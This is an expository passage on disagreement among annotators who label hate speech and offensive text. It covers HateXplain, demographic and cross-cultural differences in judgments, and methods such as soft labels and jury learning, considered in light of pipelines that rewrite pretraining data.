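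Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators a second round of questions and removed the labels they no longer stood behind. Alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The second round thus showed that errors had lowered agreement considerably, but that a good deal of disagreement remained after they were removed.

### Where annotators split in HateXplain

HateXplain is a widely used dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd-workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) reanalysed the individual labels in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. They also disagreed on 950 test posts, and on 405 of those (42.6%) they split between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues interpret this split as a sign that people agreed a post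 was bad but drew the line for hatred in different places.

The concentration is not very striking, because each of the three possible pairs of labels would account for a third of disputes if every dispute involved only two labels and disputes were spread evenly. The significance test that Muhumuza and colleagues report instead concerns how often annotators disputed posts under each label, which was 67.9% for offensive posts, 50.5% for hateful and 35.5% for normal. "Offensive" sits between the other two labels, so it would probably attract the most disputes even if annotators were merely imprecise.

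How much the boundary between hate speech and offensive posts matters to a rewriting pipeline depends on the pipeline's threshold. A pipeline that rewrites only hate speech has to decide whether to rewrite each of the 405 posts. One that also rewrites offensive posts will rewrite all 405 whichever label they get, so the disputes that affect it are among the other 545 posts, where at least one annotator saw nothing wrong. Safety Pretraining starts rewriting at "damn", so disputes about whether a text is harmful at all would affect it far more than disputes about whether it is hateful or offensive.

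The marked words offer better evidence about why people disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of words both annotators marked by the number either marked. If one person marked "stingy old goat" and the other marked "old goat", the overlap would be two thirds. Among pairs who chose different labels for a boundary post, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3 and 58.2% had one above 0.5, with some marking exactly the same words. Their average overlap was 0.586, about the same as the 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label.

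Annotators who hadn't read the post would be unlikely to mark the same words as those who had, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of these disputes. The overlap doesn't rule out ambiguity, though, because two annotators could both mark a slur when one reads it as an attack and the other as a reclaimed word. Annotators may also mark the same words because a short post with a single insult has little else to mark.

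Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could still be one person's mistake. HateXplain also has no demographic information about its annotators, so they can't tell whether dissenters shared a background or had idiosyncratic views. Their workshop paper covers one dataset and makes differences in values plausible at the boundary, but it doesn't show how common they are.

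### Recording beliefs or applying a rule

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the annotators were asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Descriptive annotation records what annotators believe. In prescriptive annotation, they set their own beliefs aside and apply one rule written by someone else.

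They tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and giving each group the same 200 tweets:

| Question put to the group | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Whether it met the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

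Since the tweets were the same and annotators were randomly assigned to groups, the guidelines almost certainly caused the rise to 0.78. The short definition had no effect, and annotators who received it seem to have used their own views even though the question told them to apply criteria. The prompts for HSPD and Generative Data Refinement give even less guidance than a short definition.

Descriptive annotation shows which texts people disagree about and keeps minority views on record. It can reveal, for instance, that judgments vary between social groups. But Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. Careless labels are also hard to detect, because nobody has specified a correct answer to compare them with.

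Prescriptive annotation makes checking easier. If two people apply the same rule and get different results, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the developer can investigate. The rule is also open to criticism, as Safety Pretraining's rubric is. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline an annotator relied on for each text, which most projects don't do. An exile whose sentence about overthrowing the government had been rewritten could then find out which guideline led to the change.

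But detailed rules can produce agreement without producing better labels. Aroyo and Welty argue that such rules "perfume" the agreement scores by forcing annotators into choices they don't believe in. The guidelines for one dataset told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in Washington counted as locating her in Washington. Annotators could all apply this rule consistently and still be wrong about where she was. Similarly, the kappa of 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment shows that annotators followed the guidelines, but not whether the guidelines set the right boundary.

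There is a strong argument that a rewriting pipeline must be prescriptive, because it has to decide what to do with each text, such as whether to keep or remove the tenant's insult. If a different annotator decided each time, the pipeline might rewrite one tenant's complaint and keep another's identical one. A single rule avoids this and lets the developer state in advance what the pipeline will change. Röttger and colleagues make a similar case for social media companies, which need moderation models that follow their content policies.

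It follows from the argument that the pipeline needs a rule for acting, but not that its developer should write the rule without first finding out what people believe. A descriptive survey might show that nearly everyone objects to threats but that people disagree about jokes about landlords. The developer could then write a rule that covers threats but not the jokes. That rule would be as prescriptive as one that covered both, and annotators could apply it just as consistently.

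Developers create a problem when they collect personal reactions and then use them as if the annotators had applied a rule. Jigsaw asked its crowd-workers a descriptive question, but pipelines now treat the resulting scores as a rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that such datasets neither capture the range of beliefs nor encode any one belief consistently.

### What a majority vote discards

Most projects settle disagreements without investigating them. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages. The most common method was a simple majority vote, used in 48 datasets. Another 27 added annotators, 8 held meetings to resolve disputes, and 9 discarded the disputed texts, which would have removed about half of HateXplain. Because 78 of the datasets include no information about who the annotators were, readers often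 cannot find out who made up the majority.

Majority voting is a cheap and effective way to correct careless mistakes. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each annotator has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and adding annotators reduces the figure further.

Plank accepts the assumption of a single correct answer for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but argues that it fails for questions such as whether a comment is toxic, where several answers may be plausible. Aroyo and Welty object that a vote also discards information about the text. In their work on medical sentences, all thirteen annotators chose the same relation for one sentence, while the most popular choice for another got only four votes. Keeping only the most popular label treats both sentences as equally settled. Aroyo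 and Welty also found that the spread of answers became stable only at around 15 to 20 annotators per sentence, far more than most hate speech datasets use.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 texts like the tenant's and asks 20 annotators whether each one is harmful. Every time, 11 (55%) call the text harmful and 9 (45%) call it harmless. The majority label is always "harmful", so the pipeline rewrites all 1,000 texts, even though 9,000 of the 20,000 judgments favoured leaving a text alone. The same rewriting model would have produced an identical corpus if all 20 annotators had called every text harmful.

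The result is also fragile. If two of the 20 annotators switched from "harmful" to "harmless" on each text, the majority would be "harmless" and the pipeline would rewrite nothing. The 9,000 judgments with no effect would then be the "harmful" ones.

Hiring more annotators makes this worse for the minority. If 55% of the population judged each text harmful and 45% did not, three randomly chosen annotators per text would produce a majority for the minority view by chance often enough to spare about 425 of the 1,000 texts. With 1,001 annotators per text, the pipeline would rewrite all but about one. Majority voting removes random errors more reliably as annotators are added, and it removes a sincere view held by nearly half the population in the same way.

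How much this matters depends on why people disagreed. If the 9,000 judgments were mistakes, the developer has lost nothing by ignoring them. If the texts were ambiguous, the rewriting model may have removed a harmless meaning along with an offensive one. If the annotators differed in values, 45% of them had no influence on the next model's training data. Plank urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels, which would at least let outsiders see the disagreement. But a model trained on the rewritten texts would still not learn about it, because the labels are in a separate file.

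## How offensiveness judgments differ between groups and cultures

A majority vote on whether a text is offensive overrules the annotators in the minority. If the minority changes from text to text, everyone gets their way on some texts and has little reason to complain. But if the same people are usually in the minority, such as the old or the devout, the majority label encodes the norms of everyone else. Which happens depends on how much judgments of offensiveness vary with who the annotators are.

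Several research teams have tested whether offensiveness judgments differ between groups by asking large, deliberately mixed pools of annotators to rate the same texts. They have found real differences, but knowing which groups a person belongs to helps very little in predicting how she will rate a given text. These findings are compatible, though seeing why takes some arithmetic.

### Traits and beliefs in the United States

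In the largest survey, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 17,280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Holding other traits constant, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of other participants of calling a comment toxic, which would raise a 30% chance to about 41%. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who hadn't, and 1.33 times as high for parents as for non-parents. People who had seen others being targeted had lower odds (0.78 times), perhaps because they had got used to such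 content.

LGBTQ+ people and devout people often want different things from a content policy, yet both groups judged content more strictly than average. To satisfy both, a developer would have to combine their objections, which would make the standard stricter than either group's own.

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, used a much smaller sample of 262 people, but one that matched the US population by sex, age and race. The participants rated 1,500 Reddit comments, about 50 each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The resulting dataset is called POPQUORN. Its results match those of the larger survey on gender but not on much else:

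| Trait | 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers (odds of calling a comment toxic) | 262 people matched to the US population (rating from 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | No significant difference | No significant difference between men and women; non-binary people 0.24 below men |
| Age | Ages 18 to 34: about 1.2 times the odds of ages 35 to 44; no further difference among older people | Ages 60 to 64: 0.31 above the youngest group; ages 25 to 29: 0.19 below it |
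| Race and ethnicity | Minorities: 1.13 times the odds of everyone else | Black people 0.29 above white people; Hispanic people 0.30 below them |
| Education | Advanced degree: 1.37 times the odds of high school only | No significant difference |

People in their early sixties objected most in Pei and Jurgens's study, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people are less used to the way people write on Reddit. Young people objected most in the larger survey, and its proposed explanation is that they have experienced more harassment. Both explanations are plausible, but the two studies used different comments, so a developer couldn't use either result to predict how age affects judgments of other text.

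The figures for race show that a broad category can hide differences between the groups within it. If Black people rate comments as more offensive than white people do, and Hispanic people rate them as less offensive, a survey that puts both into one "minority" group may find little difference between that group and white people.

None of these traits explains why somebody objects. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured beliefs as well as identities. In its first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive they found 15 posts: five prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English and five that contained swearing but no slurs. They also answered questions from a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. People who scored higher on the scale tended to find the prejudiced posts less offensive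 (r = −0.51), and their scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation between annotators' average ratings of those posts. Race accounted for only about 1%, with Black participants giving the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59.

This is somewhat circular, because one of the posts asks why there is no white history month. That resentment is much like what the scale measures, so some annotators were judging their own opinion. But crowd-workers who label data for a harm classifier also do this whenever they agree with the text.

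Annotators who were lenient about one kind of text could be strict about another. In a second study by Sap and colleagues, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rating each post. Conservatives gave posts in African American English higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism, and the gap was largest for racism ratings of posts with a variant of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. In the first study, conservatives had been more lenient about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. A standard based on conservatives' ratings would therefore be stricter than one based on liberals' ratings for some texts and more lenient for others.

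Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts with annotators' ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they describe this part as a pilot study. Still, it suggests that a classifier can end up closer to one set of beliefs without anyone choosing it.

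Safety experts and ordinary raters can also disagree about what is unsafe. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited Americans of various ages and races to rate 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, 104 remained, each of whom had rated every conversation. The crowd's majority verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts saw a problem in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. The crowd was more lenient even though a single "yes" to any of 16 questions counted as a verdict of "unsafe". The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy while the crowd gave more personal answers. Whatever the reason, a harm standard based on the experts' labels would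 flag a good deal of text that most of these raters considered acceptable.

### Across countries

All of these annotators lived in the United States. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments from Jigsaw's datasets on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Davani and colleagues found substantial differences between regions, and report that annotators in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different labels.

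Davani and colleagues also gave participants a 36-statement questionnaire measuring how much weight they give to six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. An algorithm sorted the participants into six clusters with similar answers. The mix of clusters varied by region, and the researchers conclude that individual moral values shape the regional differences in offensiveness judgments. For example, someone who cares a lot about authority may object to a joke about a judge whether she lives in Cairo or Chicago. On this account, countries differ partly because they contain different proportions of such people, so nationality is a rough proxy for values.

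Some of the regional variation may come from language instead. About 6% of the time, participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message", compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere (the region that includes China). Participants in China are unlikely to have understood English comments better than those in North America, so they may have been more reluctant to admit confusion. If so, some of their labels were guesses. All participants had described themselves as highly proficient in English, but proficient readers can still miss a contemptuous tone.

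CREHate, a dataset of hate speech labels from several countries, also shows substantial disagreement between countries. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports that CREHate's creators traced the disagreement to different interpretations of sarcasm and to personal biases on divisive topics. A developer can reduce misreadings of sarcasm by adding context or choosing annotators who know the idiom, but disagreement about divisive topics is likely to remain even then.

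Most of these studies deliberately included many borderline comments. Half of the comments in D3CODE, for instance, were ones that Jigsaw's raters had already disagreed about. The studies therefore overstate how much people disagree about ordinary web text, most of which offends nobody. But borderline texts are also the ones whose treatment depends on the choice of harm standard.

### Members of the target group and everyone else

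If the tenant's sentence about the stingy old goat targets old people, a developer might expect old annotators to judge it best. Researchers have tested similar expectations by comparing insiders, who belong to the group a text is about, with outsiders, who do not.

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35 rated the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ and a control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment. Two thirds of the comments had been selected because they mentioned one of the two groups. (The rest were a random sample of other comments.)

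Averaged over all the comments, the pools' ratings barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and not significantly different from those of the African American pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. Ratings of individual comments differed more. For about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from the LGBTQ or African American pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences mostly cancelled out in the overall averages because they went in both directions. Some must be due to chance, since two groups of five raters from the same population would also sometimes differ by a point. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments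 without large differences.

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to eight target groups. They asked 828 Americans whether machine-written posts, some placed in an invented conversation, would be toxic to the group concerned. Each post got three ratings from members of that group and three from outsiders. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

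Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, and they more often missed harm that insiders saw than the reverse. They rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did. They also tended to see harm that insiders did not see in posts about Jewish people, while the two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced for posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become so alert to prejudice against certain groups that outsiders overestimate it.

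The wording of the question may contribute to this. Outsiders had to predict how other people would feel, and someone who is unsure may think it safer to predict offence. A rewriting pipeline that relied on the outsiders' labels would rewrite some posts that Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women considered harmless, and would leave unchanged some posts that Asian people considered toxic.

Adding a conversation around the posts reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders about posts on Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups. Suvarna and colleagues still recommend treating insiders' labels as the gold standard. That is harder to do for slurs that a group has reclaimed, because insiders often disagree about them.

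A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the target group use among themselves to show solidarity or pride. Outsiders who know the word only as an insult tend to find it hateful, while insiders may find it affectionate. Chance and colleagues had 21 insiders annotate 100 texts for each of three slurs, one aimed at Black people, one at gay people and one at women. Each slur had six to nine annotators, all from a community that had reclaimed it. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the slur against women.

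Chance and colleagues tested whether missing information about the author explained the disagreement. They asked annotators whether they would report each text as hate speech if its author were an insider, and if the author were an outsider. Specifying the author left nearly all of the disagreement in place, with agreement (alpha) at 0.18 for insiders and 0.15 for outsiders. In interviews, annotators connected their views to their own histories with the words, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about what is acceptable.

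These figures are rough because there were so few annotators, and they were recruited through organisations for AI researchers. All of them were insiders, so the study can't measure how insiders' judgments differ from outsiders'. It does show that insiders disagree with each other, so a developer who hired them would still have to choose whose judgments to use. For two of the three words, Perspective API's scores were closer to the annotators' answers about outside authors than to their answers about insiders. The exception was the slur against women.

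### What group membership predicts

Inferring something about an individual from her group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Black annotators in POPQUORN gave higher offensiveness ratings on average than white annotators, but that doesn't mean a particular Black annotator will find a particular comment offensive.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues applied this idea to annotation in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), where they built a classifier with separate components for different groups of annotators. Davani and colleagues note that Orlikowski and colleagues ended up arguing against modelling annotators by group. A 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*, used a large language model. Xu, Derricks and colleagues report that this model made better predictions when trained with descriptions of the annotators than with the text alone, but that the demographic information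 did not help (*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, 2025). The model had presumably learned the habits of particular annotators.

Even the group averages are less reliable than they look. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed POPQUORN, allowing for the possibility that some people are stricter than others, and found that no annotator trait had a reliable effect by itself. The dataset's 13,036 ratings come from only 262 people, or about 50 each. If a few unusually strict people happen to be in their early sixties, an analysis that ignores differences in individual strictness will attribute their strict ratings to their age. Maurer and colleagues also found no trait with a reliable effect in a second dataset, on hate speech.

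Their method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have removed a weak but real effect. In POPQUORN, the remaining effects were mostly features of the comments, along with two combinations of comment and annotator features. In one, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. This suggests that age matters when people rate a comment containing a slur, but perhaps not at all when they rate a politely worded insult.

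*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct estimate of how much group membership explains. It calculates how much of the variation in different people's ratings of the same text each demographic trait could account for. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of this variation in the D3CODE dataset, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Two annotators from the same group were also hardly more likely to agree than two from different groups. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and sharing a group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

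These limits apply to single traits, so a combination of traits could explain more. They also don't cover beliefs, which explained far more than race did in Sap and colleagues' study of anti-Black posts. Some models do seem to benefit from demographic information. Xu and colleagues built one that sends each rating task to different specialised components depending on the annotator's identity and demographics. It outperformed every competing model in every demographic group on the data from the survey of 17,280 people. But it also learns about each annotator individually, so this comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from demographics.

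### One annotator and a hundred

Wang and colleagues explain how weak predictions for individuals can coexist with clear differences between groups. They divide each judgment into three parts:

judgment = crowd baseline + demographic shift + individual residual

In symbols, *y* = *c*(*x*) + δ(*x*, *z*) + ε. The judgment *y* is 1 if the annotator calls text *x* offensive and 0 if she does not. The baseline *c*(*x*) is the share of a broad pool of annotators who would call it offensive. The shift δ(*x*, *z*) is how much higher or lower that share is among people with demographic profile *z*. The residual ε is the part of the annotator's judgment that her profile doesn't explain, and it averages to zero.

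Differences in offensiveness judgments depend on the text as well as the group. Annotators in Japan were less likely than others to call texts in the D3CODE dataset offensive. Yet Wang and colleagues describe a post on a historically sensitive topic that a Japanese annotator found offensive and most other annotators did not.

Suppose half of a pool of annotators is old and half is young, and that 38% of the old and 18% of the young find the tenant's sentence offensive. The baseline, which is the average across the pool, is 0.28, and the group shift is 0.1 upwards for the old and 0.1 downwards for the young. If finding the sentence offensive counts as 1 and not finding it offensive counts as 0, an old annotator who objects is 0.62 above her group's average, and one who doesn't is 0.38 below it. Both residuals are several times larger than the group shift.

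Statisticians compare such quantities by squaring them. The square of the shift is 0.01, while the average squared residual, called the residual variance, is about 0.2. For a single annotator, then, the individual part is 20 times as large as the demographic part. When we average the judgments of *n* annotators from the same group, the residuals partly cancel and their variance falls to 0.2/*n*. The shift is the same for all of them, so it does not cancel:

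| Annotators averaged | Squared shift | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

With a hundred annotators, the demographic part is five times as large as the individual part. If we repeatedly drew a hundred old annotators, about 28% to 48% of them would object in 19 draws out of 20. For a hundred young annotators, the range would be about 10% to 26%. The two averages would therefore be enough to tell which group was old, though one person's answer would not be a reliable guide to their age group.

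In this example, age explains only about 5% of the variation in judgments, less than the 6.2% maximum that Wang and colleagues report. Yet old people are more than twice as likely as young people to object. Age can therefore explain little of the variation even when the difference between age groups is one most people would consider large.

The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about small groups. Pei and Jurgens found that white annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' scores in an earlier dataset, compared with only about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They infer that white people probably did most of the earlier rating. But each comment received about nine ratings from a sample that matched the US population, so a typical comment had several white raters and perhaps one Black rater. A single rating is far noisier than an average of several, which would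 lower the correlation even if the groups had identical views.

Wang and colleagues checked their explanation by having language models predict ratings with and without information about the annotators. When they only prompted the models, balanced accuracy on individual ratings stayed at about 59% with or without the information. When they averaged the predictions for each text over all its annotators, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 without the information to 0.128 when the models reasoned about it.

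Demographic details about the annotators seem to have improved the predictions by making the models less confident that everyone would agree. Wang and colleagues found that without these details, the models predicted for 37% of the texts that fewer than 10% of people would object, when this was true of only 17%. With the details, the models made this prediction for about 26%. Knowing which groups object to what probably wasn't the main cause of the improvement, because upward and downward shifts largely cancel in an average over the whole pool.

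When a harm classifier learns from thousands of labels, the quirks of individual annotators largely cancel out, but any tendency they share remains. Suppose the developer rewrites a text when the classifier estimates that at least 30% of people would find it offensive. An accurate classifier trained on labels from old annotators would give the tenant's sentence a score of 0.38, so the pipeline would rewrite it. The score would be 0.18 with labels from young annotators and 0.28 with an equal mixture, so in both cases the pipeline would leave the sentence unchanged. Hiring ten times as many annotators of the same age would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't change the result.

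The rule then applies to every similar text in the corpus. If a shift of 0.1 in score would push 2% of a billion documents over the threshold, the choice of annotators would decide whether the pipeline rewrote those 20 million documents. A trait that is useless for predicting one person's opinion can therefore still greatly affect what a model learns.

Choosing a different rater pool may change which texts a pipeline rewrites without changing how many. The African American, LGBTQ and control pools had similar average ratings over 25,500 comments because their differences on particular comments went in both directions. To find out whether the choice of pool mattered, a developer would therefore have to compare the texts rewritten under each pool.

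## Label distributions and the methods that preserve them

A developer who hires a pool of annotators can keep every label instead of reducing them to one verdict per text. She can then train a classifier to reproduce the disagreement and decide later how much objection warrants rewriting a text. Some methods keep only the share of annotators who chose each label. Others also record which annotator chose which label, which takes more data but allows more kinds of decisions.

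### What a majority label and a mean leave out

The label distribution for a text *x* gives the proportion *p*(*y* | *x*) of the annotator population that would choose each possible label *y*. A developer can only estimate these proportions from the annotators she hires. If 9 of 20 call a text harmless, her estimate for "harmless" is 0.45.

*Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) contrasts this distribution with the single most likely label, which classifiers are more often trained to predict even though it doesn't show how close the vote was.

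If there are only two labels, scored 0 and 1, the mean is simply the share of annotators who chose 1, so it loses nothing. On a longer scale, a mean can hide a dispute. Suppose 20 annotators rate two comments from 0 (not toxic) through 1 (slightly toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic):

| Comment | Ratings | Mean | Majority label if 1 or more counts as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke that divides people | 15 annotators give 0, 5 give 4 | 1 | Not toxic |
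| A mildly rude remark | All 20 give 1 | 1 | Toxic |

A pipeline that used the mean would treat the two comments the same way. One that used the majority label would rewrite the remark that everyone finds slightly rude and keep the joke that a quarter of the annotators find extremely toxic.

The full distribution separates the two comments but doesn't show who objected. If 28% of annotators object to the tenant's sentence, they could be mostly old people or a random mix. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that someone who has to act on a disagreement usually needs to know how many people disagree, who they are and why they disagree.

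### Soft labels

The simplest way to preserve a distribution is to train on it directly, as a soft label. Training adjusts a classifier to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from their targets. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If *q* is the target distribution and *p* is the prediction, it is

*H*(*q*, *p*) = −Σ *q*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*)

Suppose two annotators call a post hate speech and one calls it offensive. In the order hate speech, normal, offensive, the soft label is (2/3, 0, 1/3), while the majority label is (1, 0, 0). If a classifier predicts (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), its loss against the soft label is

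−(2/3 × ln 0.60 + 1/3 × ln 0.30) ≈ 0.34 + 0.40 = 0.74

"Normal" contributes nothing because nobody chose it. A more confident prediction compares as follows:

| Prediction | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.04 | 1.33 |

Training on the majority label therefore moves the classifier towards near certainty that the post is hate speech, while training on the soft label moves it towards a probability of two-thirds.

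Some researchers instead use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which subtracts the target's entropy, a measure of how divided the annotators were. The entropy here is 0.64, so the two soft-label losses become 0.11 and 0.69, and a perfect prediction would score 0. Subtracting the entropy doesn't change what the classifier learns, because the entropy depends only on the annotators' labels.

Soft labels require no extra annotation if a developer already has several labels per text, and they require no information about the annotators. However, they treat annotators as interchangeable. A classifier trained on them can predict that 28% of people will object to a text, but not that older people are more likely to object.

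### One output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained classifiers to predict each annotator's labels separately, partly because majority labels can be inconsistent. If different people label two posts containing the same phrase, the majority label may be hate speech for one post and not for the other, even if each annotator is consistent.

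The most successful design by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues has a shared network that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. A small separate component for each annotator, called a head, then uses those numbers to predict how that annotator would label the text. Training updates each head using only its own annotator's labels, but updates the shared network using everyone's. To obtain a single answer, they took a majority vote among all the heads.

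They tested the design on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post and 4,800 posts per annotator. The design predicted the majority label with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. (F1 combines the share of hate speech a classifier finds with the share of posts it flags that are hate speech, here on a scale to 100.) Training the design took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label classifier. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158 minutes. This approach scored only 53.5 because each model learned from only one annotator's labels.

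The spread of the heads' predictions also tracked annotators' disagreement better than the classifier's confidence did, and it was much larger on posts where the vote among the heads was wrong.

Each annotator's head needs plenty of labels, however. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit comments, 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training examples. Some heads had no examples of the emotion they were supposed to detect. The design did better than the majority-label classifier on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 annotators, it did better on four, although the differences were small.

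One remedy, used in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group instead of each person. This did better than both majority voting and individual modelling, with less computation.

Another method models texts and annotators jointly. The labels can be arranged in a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator, where nearly all the cells are empty because most annotators haven't rated most texts. DisCo ("Distribution from Context"), which Weerasooriya and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a numerical description of each text and each annotator and uses both to fill in cells. It predicts how a particular annotator would label a text, how annotators in general would label it, and how that annotator labels texts overall. When the annotators are unknown, it can average over the annotators in its training data.

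*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found that DisCo also struggled when each annotator had supplied few labels. On one dataset with three possible labels, DisCo confidently learned a single label for over 75% of the texts and several labels for only about 12%.

### Choosing a jury

Averaging over all the annotators in a dataset gives most influence to whichever groups supplied the most of them. Gordon and colleagues let the user choose the mixture instead. In jury learning, the user fills twelve seats by specifying traits, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system then

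- draws real annotators from the dataset who fit the seats;
- predicts how each of them would rate the text;
- averages the twelve ratings into a jury score;
- repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median score.

The median protects the verdict from a few odd juries or badly modelled jurors.

If a developer rewrites texts that at least 30% of jurors object to, a jury split evenly between old and young would still leave the tenant's sentence unchanged, because 28% would object on average. With eight old and four young jurors, about 31% would object, and the pipeline would rewrite the sentence. Jury learning can search for such counterfactual juries by finding the smallest change in composition that would reverse a verdict. A user can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by adding women when a comment concerns women.

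Gordon and colleagues trained the system on the survey in which 17,280 people rated comments from 0 to 4. A standard classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. The error was 0.81 for a version that used only annotators' groups and 0.61 for the full system, which also modeled individuals, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. The full system's errors were also more even, at 0.65 points for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the standard classifier.

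They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the results. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original annotator pool, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 14% of comments. That is a large effect for a choice most developers make without noticing when they accept whoever happened to label the data.

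Jury learning requires demographic information about annotators, which many datasets lack. Its accuracy also varies by dataset. When Xu and colleagues compared several systems on five datasets, jury learning was often among the best alternatives to their own model but did much worse on this survey. One reason may be that only 40% of annotators in their version of the survey data appeared in both training and test sets, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. The system has little information about a juror whose ratings it hasn't seen.

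### Describing annotators by their traits or values

A model could predict a new annotator's labels from a useful description of her. Wang and colleagues found that demographic traits, the obvious candidate, help little with individuals even when models are trained to use them. When the trained models used demographic profiles and reasoned explicitly about them, they became slightly worse at predicting individual labels, but their mean squared error for the average judgment of each text's annotators fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

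In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short profile of the values that might explain them. A profile might record, for example, that someone tolerates swearing but dislikes stereotypes. A second model uses the profile to predict the person's ratings of other texts.

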